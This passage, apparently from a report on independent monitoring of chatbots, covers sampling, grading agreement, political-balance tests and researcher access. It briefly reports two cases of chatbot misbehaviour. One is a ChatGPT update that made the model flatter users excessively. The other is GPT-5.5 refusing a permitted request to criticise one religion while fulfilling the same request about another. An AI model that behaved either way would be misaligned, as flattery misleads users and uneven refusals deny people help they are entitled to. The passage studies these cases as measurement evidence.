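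The number of times a monitor needs to run each prompt depends on the model. Over the whole study, GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 173 of the 3,121 passages, sometimes repeating them and sometimes refusing. DeepSeek was inconsistent on only three of the passages in Chinese, so one refusal from DeepSeek is fairly good evidence that it would refuse again. Running prompts several times probably also matters more in the chat interface, where Wang and colleagues found lower consistency.

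Repeating a question helps show how a chatbot answers that question, but says much less about its overall error rate. Suppose a monitor can collect 1,000 answers. If it asks 50 questions 20 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the sample is only as informative about the overall rate as about 95 independent answers. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would give a more precise estimate. But if the monitor wants to know whether a chatbot has stopped giving voters the right registration deadline, it should compare 20 answers to that question from before the suspected change with 20 from after.

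A sensible compromise is to ask many questions once, then repeat the ones whose answers seem to have changed. Submitting each of AI Watchman's passages 20 times would take 62,420 prompts per model. One pass takes about ten days, so 20 passes at the same speed would take more than six months.

The repeats also protect against false alarms. If a monitor tested each of AI Watchman's 52 categories for a change and accepted a 5 percent risk of error each time, it would expect two or three false alarms in every round. The abortion category was especially prone to them, since a jump from 0 to 20 percent in GPT-5's refusals came from just two passages. The finding is believable because of the 100 repeats and the unrelated passage that GPT-4.1 never refused. Monitors have to run such checks quickly, though, because a company may reverse the change within days.

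### How often to ask

AI Watchman checks OpenAI's moderation filter every week and questions the models every two weeks, but each round of questions takes about ten days. A change halfway through a round affects only the later answers, so it looks smaller than it is. The system also dates each answer by when its batch finished, so a journalist matching a change to a news event should allow for some uncertainty in the date.

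A monitor with a limited budget could spread its questions out instead. About 1,090 answers a month comes to 36 a day, which is too few to say much about any one day, but the monitor can pool the answers from the days before a suspected change and compare them with those from the days after. Spreading the questions out also prevents a temporary fault from spoiling a whole month's results. The television violence researchers spread their recordings over 20 weeks for a similar reason, to keep an unusual week from skewing their results. The monitor should repeat some questions every day, or it may mistake an easier set of questions for an improvement.

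### Has the chatbot changed, or have the questions?

NewsGuard tests chatbots on ten false claims, which it replaces every month. According to its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims in 20 percent of their answers that month. In August the figure was 35 percent, which NewsGuard compared with the previous year's 18 percent. If it had used the July figure instead, it would have found almost no increase.

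The chatbots may have become much worse in a month, but August's claims may also have been harder. NewsGuard asks every chatbot about the same ten claims, so the result depends heavily on which claims it picks, even with 300 answers. Suppose the share of answers that repeat a claim typically varies by 20 points from one claim to another. The average would then move by at least 15 points from one month to the next about one time in eleven, even if no chatbot changed.

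Monitors can fix this by repeating the old questions alongside the new ones. If NewsGuard had repeated July's claims in August and found that chatbots got 22 percent of them wrong, it could have attributed about 2 points of the 15-point rise to the chatbots and 13 to the new claims. Similarly, when statistical offices replace a product in a price index, they compare the old and new products' prices in the same month so that they don't mistake the switch for inflation.

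However, a claim usually gets easier for chatbots after the month in which it spread. NewsGuard points out that they begin to cite fact checks and reliable reporting as these appear. A chatbot could therefore do better on July's claims in August even if its maker hasn't improved it. To check for this, a monitor can ask the questions with and without web search, if the product allows. If the answers improve only with search on, the cause is probably new web pages or a better search tool rather than a better model.

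Asking three sets of questions in every round would separate most of these explanations. The first set is public and stays the same, so anyone can repeat the test. The second also stays the same but is secret, which makes it harder for companies to prepare. The third is new each round, to keep up with what people are asking.

| Fixed public questions | Fixed secret questions | New questions | Likeliest explanation |
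|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | The chatbot improved |
| Better | No change | No change | Someone corrected the published questions, or the web now contains their answers |
| Better | Better | No change | Older subjects became easier |
| No change | No change | Worse | The new questions are harder |

The table is only a guide, because two causes can act at once. For example, a chatbot might improve in the same month that the monitor chooses harder questions, leaving the chatbot's score on new questions unchanged. Each set also needs to be large enough to reveal a change. If the secret set contains only 30 questions, asked once each, the monitor may find no change even though the chatbot has changed.

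A monitor can't keep its questions completely secret, because the company receives them every time the monitor asks. The monitor can make them harder to spot by varying the wording, using several accounts and mixing them with ordinary questions. It should test any new wording alongside the old, since a small change in phrasing can alter the answer.

Readers also have to trust that the monitor didn't swap its secret questions to get a more dramatic result. To reassure them, the monitor can start by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that anyone can calculate from the questions but that doesn't reveal them. When it retires the questions a year later, it publishes them so that anyone can check that they produce the same code. It can then replace a quarter of the secret set every three months, asking the outgoing and incoming questions together for one round to keep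 the trend unbroken.

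## How should answers be graded when reasonable people disagree?

A monitor with a perfect sample of answers still has to decide which ones count as failures, and that decision can change which chatbot ranks best. Gemini, for instance, ranked last overall in the broadcasters' study but first on factual accuracy. The table shows the percentage of each chatbot's answers with a significant problem, calculated from the EBU's published counts.

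| Significant problem with | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Direct quotes (answers containing one) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster (answers drawing on its journalism) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Missing context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
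| Any of these | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 |

Of Gemini's 675 answers, 483 had a significant sourcing problem but 94 had a significant factual problem, compared with 135 of ChatGPT's 678. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT on accuracy is probably real, but its lead over Perplexity is small enough to be due to chance. Gemini was a poor choice for anyone who checks the news before repeating it, because 42 percent of its answers had no link to a specific page, but someone who never clicks links might reasonably have preferred it. The bottom row doesn't help either reader choose, because it counts a missing link and a false death toll each as one failed answer.

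Even "accuracy" has more than one meaning. The EBU's headline accuracy figures also include misquotations, and Gemini misquoted people so often that the four chatbots are nearly level, at 18 to 22 percent. The ranking also depends on how serious an inaccuracy must be to count as a failure. Journalists called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and otherwise recorded it as minor. If minor inaccuracies also count, excluding the separate question about quotes, Copilot and Perplexity come first with failure rates of about 45 and 46 percent, Gemini falls to third with 50, and ChatGPT is last with 51.

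### What should a refusal count as?

NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that ten chatbots, given 30 prompts each, repeated false claims in 40 percent of their answers, gave no real response in 22 percent and debunked the claim in 38 percent. These percentages correspond to 121, 65 and 114 of the 300 answers. NewsGuard counted both false answers and non-responses as failures, which gave a "fail" rate of 62 percent. A monitor that counted only false answers as failures would get 40 percent, or 51 percent if it also left the non-responses out of the total (121 of 235).

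The choice also affects trends. According to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* and NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the share of false answers rose from 30 to 31 percent between July 2024 and March 2025, while the fail rate fell from 59 to 42 percent.

No single rule suits every question. A chatbot that doesn't answer a voter's question about a registration deadline has failed the voter, though less badly than one that gives the wrong date. But when someone asks for help spreading a false story, most people would want the chatbot to refuse. Under NewsGuard's definitions, a debunk has to refute the claim or call it misinformation, so a chatbot that only declined to write propaganda would have added to the fail rate.

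The broadcasters left refusals out of their percentages, although their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. This made almost no difference because there were few refusals. In other studies, leaving them out can hide the bias researchers are looking for. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat countries differently in scenarios about international conflicts. Two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22 and 14 percent of pairs. No other model did so in more than 3 percent. When the researchers excluded pairs with refusals or rejected premises, both Qwen models looked substantially less biased.

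A monitor should publish refusals as a separate figure. It should also decide for each question, before collecting answers, whether refusing would be acceptable.

### How often do graders agree?

Suppose two coders grade the same 200 answers. Each marks 40 as faulty, and they give the same grade to 170, or 85 percent. That is only five percentage points more than either would agree with a coder who passed every answer without reading it.

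Cohen's kappa, the score that Lim used to compare fact-checkers, corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Two coders who each marked 20 percent of answers as faulty at random would both choose "faulty" 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both choose "fine" 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). That makes p<sub>e</sub> 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. The lazy coder's kappa would be zero. The raw counts also show weak agreement, since both coders flagged only 25 of the 55 answers that at least one of them flagged.

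Kappa works for two coders who have graded the same answers. A monitor needs Krippendorff's alpha if it has more than two coders, if different coders grade different answers, or if some disagreements are worse than others. The formula is

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement between coders and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement one would expect by chance. In the example of the 200 answers, alpha is also 0.53. On a scale such as "no problem, minor problem, significant problem", alpha can treat a disagreement between the two ends as more serious than a disagreement between neighbouring grades. In one common version, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

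Alpha would have suited the broadcasters' study, in which 271 journalists used a three-step scale, but the EBU published neither alpha nor kappa. It did report that the share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8 percent at one broadcaster to 40 percent at another. For significant problems of any kind, the range was 26 to 67 percent. Some of this variation may be due to small samples, since each set had only about 120 answers, or to chatbots being worse in some languages. The EBU accepts that journalists probably also applied the scale differently.

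The broadcasters briefed the journalists in detail and hid the chatbots' names from them, and project staff checked every significant problem that a journalist reported. This check was better at removing false alarms than at finding faults the journalists had missed. A second journalist could have graded one answer in ten without seeing the first grade, which would have given readers an agreement score for modest extra work. The four broadcasters that worked in English could also have graded each other's answers to find out whether some newsrooms were stricter.

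### Are automated graders more reliable than people?

Some of the broadcasters' journalists said that checking one answer could take several hours. An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, takes only seconds, so a monitor that wants daily results will probably have to use one.

Kirgis and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation for eight behaviours, such as flattery and pushing back. The two assistants' scores had a correlation of only 0.41 across the individual behaviours, and 0.52 when the researchers combined the behaviours into good and bad. The researchers think more training and fewer overlapping categories would have improved agreement. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other assistant.

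That could mean GPT-5 was the best grader of the three. If each person's score is the true level of flattery plus random error, and two people's scores correlate at 0.41, then the scores of a grader with no error would correlate with each person's at √0.41, or 0.64. But graders can also agree because they share a mistake, as Uscinski said of fact-checkers. All three may, for example, have mistaken ordinary warmth for flattery. The assistants were also undergraduates, not psychiatrists, and GPT-5 was grading products made by its own developer, OpenAI.

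The study's main results held whichever grader the researchers used. This is good evidence that ChatGPT-5 behaved better than ChatGPT-4o, but weaker evidence for the exact amount of flattery the study measured in either model.

A monitor can learn more about an automated grader by giving it answers with known faults. It could take 200 correct answers about voting, change a date in half of them, and count how many of the wrong dates the grader catches and how many correct answers it rejects. The monitor could also test a grader of political balance by swapping the party names in an answer and checking whether the grade changes when it shouldn't.

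### Measuring political balance

Unlike a date, political balance cannot be checked against an official source, and AI companies define it differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which the company sent each model pairs of requests from opposing sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A grader then judged whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic scores refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views separately.

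OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer individually, with the stated goal of objectivity. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI used about 500 questions, asking about each of 100 topics from five political positions. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. But most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher.

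*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an answer that would probably get different grades under the two companies' approaches. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make "a blanket attack" and offered narrower criticism of particular laws and movements, with reminders that Muslims are diverse. The answer about Christianity would probably pass OpenAI's test, because the user had asked for one-sided criticism. It would probably fail Anthropic's, because a user who made the same request about Islam got less help.

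An answer can also pass Anthropic's test and fail OpenAI's. Suppose a chatbot answers an angry liberal's question about the border in a way that makes the user angrier, and does the same for an angry conservative. The chatbot treats both users equally, but each answer amplifies the user's view.

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, use two scores to catch such cases. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the framing is similar in both answers, and "helpfulness consistency" measures how useful the answers are. A chatbot that hedges everything scores well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness, while one that adopts the user's slant does the reverse. Of seven leading models, Mistral Medium 3.5 came second for helpfulness but sixth for sentiment. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness,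 the sentiment score rose and the helpfulness score fell by about as much.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, however, because the researchers grade each answer separately and average the scores. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would get the same score as a model that half-helps both. Checking whether a model helped both sides equally would require comparing the two sides' scores.

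Paired tests also assume that the two requests deserve equal treatment. Anthropic's grader checks for similar strength of evidence, but sometimes the evidence for one policy is better, and a chatbot that reported this accurately could lose marks. Anthropic could reply that it is testing whether the model will help both sides, not whether both are right. That is a good reply when the user wants a persuasive essay, but it is less convincing when the user asks the model to evaluate the evidence, a task the test also includes.

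Academics have tried to find a standard that the companies don't set themselves. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses real parliamentary votes instead of the political quizzes common in earlier research. Those quizzes typically have only 20 to 65 questions, and models may change their answers when someone rewords a statement slightly. Voting records can show which parties a model's views resemble, but a model with clear views could still help everyone equally well.

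Another possibility is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at the school, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left. This is useful evidence about which models people trust, but weaker evidence of unfairness, because in the 1985 experiment with news about Beirut, both sides thought the same reports were biased against them.

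### Same rules, different grades

Graders who follow the same rules can still disagree about balance. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had three automated graders apply Anthropic's rules to the same 2,419 pairs of texts in 16 languages. Google's grader passed 85.9 percent of the pairs and OpenAI's passed 97.2 percent. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. These figures imply that the two agreed on about 88 percent of pairs, but most of that agreement could have come from chance because both passed the large majority of pairs.

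In most of the disputed pairs, one answer argued the case as requested and the other fell short, for example by rebutting each of its own arguments. OpenAI's grader passed such pairs because both answers had some substance. The researchers examined 12 disputed pairs and agreed with Google's grader on 11. The third grader, from the Canadian company Cohere, rated Cohere's own model 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders did. But all three found the same topics the most uneven, and in the same direction. A monitor could therefore have reported with some confidence that models were less balanced on immigration than on most other subjects, but not that 14 percent of all pairs were unbalanced.

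Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar problem in the company's own test. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude graded such pairs as failures because that answer hadn't done what the user asked.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of even-handedness grades, and that people agreed on only 85 percent in a similar exercise. If every grader passed 90 percent of pairs, which is roughly the average score in Anthropic's test, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.56 for the models and 0.17 for the people. These values are only illustrative, because the people may have graded different material. But if people agree only slightly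 more often than chance about what is even-handed, the models' greater consistency may mean only that they have learned the same convention.

### A procedure for disputed grades

A monitor should start by recording what anyone can observe. The broadcasters' toolkit lists 38 kinds of fault, and a simple program can find some of them, such as an answer without links. Others, such as an over-confident tone or a missing viewpoint, require judgement. If a chatbot is asked whether voters should have to show photo ID, the monitor can record whether it answered, which arguments it gave for each side and whether the links work. Graders should wait until this is done to decide whether the answer is fair, and people who reject their verdict can still use the record.

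A monitor should report the score for each criterion separately, as Gerbner did with the components of his violence index. If it also wants to give an overall score, it should publish the weights and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. If Gemini ranks first under one set of weights and last under another, readers need to know that more than they need the overall score.

For judgements about politics, graders should hold different views. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the neutrality of two online encyclopaedias, uses automated graders chosen partly for their ideological diversity and gives them a written definition of neutrality. A monitor using human graders could recruit equal numbers from the left and the right and publish their grades separately. Suppose that, out of 200 answers, the left-leaning graders call 30 unfair, the right-leaning graders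 call 50 unfair, and 12 are on both lists. Those 12 make a much stronger case against the chatbot than the other 56, which the monitor should report as disputed. Automated graders should come from several companies, and no company's model should be the only judge of its own chatbot.

The monitor should publish an agreement score for each criterion, because graders may agree closely about dates and hardly at all about tone. It should also report each grader's results separately, as Amayuelas and colleagues did. If the order of two chatbots on a criterion depends on the grader, the monitor shouldn't rank one above the other on that criterion.

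Companies should see the failed answers and the reasons for the grades before publication, much as NewsGuard contacts news sites before marking them down. They should have a fixed time to reply, and the monitor should publish the reply even if the grade doesn't change. If a company points out, for example, that a registration deadline had changed the day before the test and that its chatbot was right, the monitor has to regrade that question for every chatbot. Otherwise the scores will favour the companies that complain most.

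A correction made after publication should include its date and the old figure. Anthropic did this eleven days after publishing its test, when it added a note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had acknowledged opposing views in 35 percent of answers, not 28 percent.

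## What access do monitors need, and what can they get?

A monitor can grade only the answers it has collected, and the company that runs the chatbot may not want it to collect them. American television networks similarly once didn't want people to tape the news.

### Who may record the news?

The Vanderbilt Television News Archive began after Paul Simpson, a Nashville insurance executive, learned on a visit to New York that the networks weren't keeping their newscasts. He offered Vanderbilt University money to record them, and taping started just before the 1968 Republican convention, according to the American Historical Association (2004). Staff indexed every story, and anyone doing research could borrow a tape of a whole broadcast or a compilation of selected stories.

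CBS sued Vanderbilt in December 1973, arguing that it alone had the right to copy its "performance" of the evening news. Vanderbilt was charging borrowers $30 per hour of edited tape, which its librarian told the Association of College & Research Libraries barely covered the cost of copying. CBS instead licensed the National Archives to record its news and make copies available at the Archives' branches and at presidential libraries, but the association reported that the licence allowed no editing except the removal of commercials. A researcher could not have ordered a tape of every story on one subject, as Vanderbilt's borrowers did. CBS would also have chosen who kept the record of its own work.

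Congress was already rewriting copyright law, and Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee proposed an exception for news archives. The Copyright Act of 1976 lets libraries and archives copy news programmes and lend "a limited number of copies and excerpts". They must not seek commercial advantage and must open their collections to outside researchers. According to the House report, available on GovInfo, the exception covers the networks' daily newscasts but not magazine programmes. CBS and Vanderbilt then dropped the lawsuit, so no court decided whether the earlier taping had been legal.

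The exception suited only the technology of 1976. Thirty years later Vanderbilt was digitising more than 40,000 hours of tape, but it could still only lend copies. Its librarian, Gherman, told the Copyright Office in *Written comment on Section 108* (2006) that streaming would count as a public performance, which the law didn't permit. CNN had let the archive stream its broadcasts for two years, and nobody had reported any abuse.

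TVEyes, a commercial service, recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and charged clients $500 a month to search the recordings and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News sued, and in February 2018 an appeals court ruled that letting clients watch the clips was not fair use, mainly because it deprived Fox of licensing revenue. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc* (2018). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December (Copyright Alliance, *Fox News Network v. TVEyes*).

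The University of Virginia Library's *Distinguishing Library and Archival Uses of TV News from TVEyes* (2018) argues that the ruling should have little effect on non-profit archives. They don't charge researchers for access, and they keep old broadcasts, whereas TVEyes deleted its recordings after 32 days. The library also points out that Fox's clip service forbade customers to disparage the network, so a critic who needed Fox's permission to use a clip would have had to stop criticising Fox.

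Copyright is a smaller obstacle for chatbot monitors, because OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give users ownership of the answers they receive. Their main obstacle is the contract, since people must accept OpenAI's terms to open a ChatGPT account, whereas nobody had to sign anything to watch CBS. A chatbot version of Baker's exception would have to address such terms, because the 1976 law leaves a library's contractual obligations in force.

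### Seven kinds of access

The table starts with what monitors already have and ends with what companies have most reason to withhold.

| Access | What a monitor could find out | Privacy or security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | What the chatbot tells a new user today | Almost none |
| Permission to automate questions | How often it makes mistakes, and whether the rate is changing | Heavier traffic, and rivals could pose as researchers to copy answers |
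| Notice of changes to models and system prompts | Whether a change in the answers followed a change by the company | Details may help people get round safeguards |
| A version label on each answer | Whether two answers came from the same system | Very little |
| Preserved old versions | How an earlier model answers a question nobody asked at the time | Old security flaws stay usable |
| Aggregated usage data | How common each kind of question is | Small groups of users may be recognisable |
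| Samples of real conversations | How often real users get bad answers | Severe, since people confide in chatbots |

Notice of a change is most useful in advance, because the monitor can then run an extra round of questions just before the change and another just after. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. It then promised to announce even subtle changes. Companies differ in what they publish. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about model components and incidents among the obstacles to monitoring.

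A version label could be a short code that changes whenever the company alters the model, the system prompt, a filter or the search tool. It needn't reveal what changed. Steel and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's filters from that of its different models. With such labels, they could have sorted the app's answers by version and compared like with like. OpenAI's API has offered a similar code, called a system fingerprint, but monitors need one most in the chat interface.

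Preserved versions would be of limited help. An old model connected to today's web would draw on pages written since last year, so its answers could differ from those people got then. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to let outsiders question them.

Usage data would help monitors weight their results. In September 2025 OpenAI and academic economists published a study of how people use ChatGPT. Software classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them, and it put about a quarter under "seeking information". That category is too broad to show how many people ask about voting, or how many of those ask in Spanish. Finer categories would let NewsGuard, for example, weight neutral and loaded questions by how common they are. OpenAI could protect users' identities by withholding any category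 with too few users.

Monitors need samples of conversations to measure directly how often real users get bad answers, but this is by far the riskiest kind of access. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, with names replaced by numbers. Reporters soon identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches. Chatbot conversations are usually longer and more personal than searches, so removing names would protect people even less.

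In January 2026, a judge nevertheless upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for their copyright case against the company. The publishers' lawyers and experts must keep the conversations confidential, so the order is not a model for open publication, but it suggests that companies can prepare such samples when they have to. It would be safer for a public monitor to send its grading software to the company and receive only the totals. The monitor would then have to trust the company to draw the sample fairly, unless an auditor checked.

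Version labels and permission to automate seem the best things to ask for first. They would remove much of the uncertainty in current studies, and neither requires anyone to see a user's conversation.

### What do the terms of use allow?

OpenAI's European terms forbid users from extracting answers "automatically or programmatically". OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to extract data only as permitted through the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit access by bots or scripts unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. A monitor may therefore automate questions through the API, but someone has to type them in the chat interface. The API often gives different answers from the ones the public sees.

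Typing questions by hand is feasible for a single study but very tedious for permanent monitoring. A round of about 1,090 answers per chatbot is enough to detect a rise in errors from 20 to 25 percent. Monthly rounds for four chatbots would mean typing about 145 questions a day. At two minutes each, including copying the answer, this would take one person nearly five hours a day.

The companies have good reasons for these rules. Rivals can train their own models on answers collected in bulk, and automated traffic costs money. But a company could meet both concerns by letting approved monitors ask up to, say, 500 questions a day, which is far too few to train a competitive model.

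Anthropic's terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Anthropic probably wrote this with abuse in mind, but a report that Claude gives voters the wrong deadline could harm its reputation too. The clause is vaguer than Fox's ban on disparagement, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against publishing such a report.

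In the United States, a researcher who breaks such terms is more likely to lose an account than to face prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington held that merely breaking a website's terms would not violate the main American law against computer hacking. The ruling doesn't stop a company from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract.

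The companies' researcher programmes help with cost, which Metaxa and Engler describe as the most immediate barrier to monitoring. OpenAI has offered academics up to $1,000 in API credit, and Anthropic gives free credit for some safety research. But the credit pays only for the API, and the company decides who gets it.

### Promises not to punish researchers

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which asked AI companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules for disclosing their findings. The technical one would protect their accounts, since automated misuse detection can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers so that companies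 wouldn't choose their own critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The most serious objection to protecting researchers is that someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow the disclosure rules, and Brundage and colleagues want any safe harbour to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody answers for harm done during a test. The objection is much weaker for monitors that ask everyday questions, because someone who pretends to be a monitor to ask about registration deadlines gains nothing dangerous. Companies could therefore offer these monitors protection now, while the argument about more dangerous tests continues.

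*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) also proposed standard fault reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected company. A fault in one model often appears in others, and a researcher who finds it may not know whom to tell.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the closest thing to a safe harbour that large companies have accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, companies promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their most capable models and publishing the results, if the evaluators leave users' data alone and follow a disclosure policy. Companies can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

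That is a real concession, but it covers only research into severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The list also includes harmful manipulation, which might bring in some political research. A study of whether Gemini misquotes the BBC would almost certainly not qualify. Companies' own bounty programmes tend to be narrower still. When OpenAI invited outsiders to attack its biological safeguards in 2025, it made them sign non-disclosure agreements, which a monitor that exists to publish couldn't accept.

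American law has not given monitors the access they need. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, concluding that their difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of accounts and terms of use. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect the monitoring and auditing of language models by law.

### Rights to data in Europe

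On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The law's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet them, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Fines can reach 6 percent of global revenue. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that Grok, part of the social network X, was already under investigation under the same law.

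Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. Under one, a regulator can vet researchers and require a company to give them non-public data for work on "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. For ChatGPT, that regulator would be Ireland's, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. OpenAI could ask for changes to a request if it endangered security or trade secrets. A vetted team might seek usage data by topic, or a log of changes to the system prompt. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

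Unvetted researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This right is easy to apply to a social network, where posts stay on the page, but it is less clear what it means for ChatGPT. A monitor could argue that any answer available to an anonymous visitor is public, and that OpenAI must therefore let researchers collect such answers automatically. The Commission gave this argument some support in December 2025 when it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts. But OpenAI could reply that a post, unlike a chatbot's answer, exists whether or not a researcher asks for it.

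It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, and the chatbot as a whole has more. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system". Otherwise, researchers could have a right to data only about answers for which ChatGPT searched the web.

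The research must also concern risks in the EU, so a study of what ChatGPT tells voters in Michigan wouldn't qualify, even if the fault it found also affected voters in Munich.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, gives public monitors much less access. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and report serious incidents to the Commission. None of these requirements gives an outside group the right to send a chatbot automated queries or to learn when its system prompt changed.

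### Canada and the United States

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would regulate chatbots as one of three kinds of service, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). Companies would have to publish safety plans, and a new commission could audit and inspect them. The bill also has a process for accredited researchers to obtain "certain platform data", according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. It is unclear from that phrase whether the data would include chatbot conversations or version histories.

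The bill isn't law yet. It was before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Geist told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the new rules are probably several years away even if Parliament acts quickly, so a monitor planning its work for 2027 shouldn't count on them.

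The United States has no general federal law that gives researchers access to chatbots. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe risks from powerful models.

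Another Californian law, SB 243, deals more directly with ordinary users' experience. Operators of companion chatbots must publish how they respond to users who mention suicide. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will post the data online. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. The published number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that the chatbot got better at recognising a crisis or that more users were in one.

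### What regulators see and the public doesn't

Many of these laws give the most revealing material to officials. Under SB 53, companies report serious safety incidents to a state agency, which may publish only anonymised summaries. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and measure their effects on children. The commission can demand internal documents that no monitor could get, but it must protect trade secrets in what it publishes.

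Regulators need this access, and confidentiality makes companies more candid. But a regulator that can see everything may lack the staff to review it all, or may prefer not to embarrass a company it works with. Citizens can't judge its decisions without some evidence of their own. When Reporters Without Borders and the French regulator disagreed about CNews, anyone with recordings could check the broadcasts. If a regulator clears a chatbot based on confidential logs, outsiders can only test the chatbot themselves.

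### What can public monitors do without deeper access?

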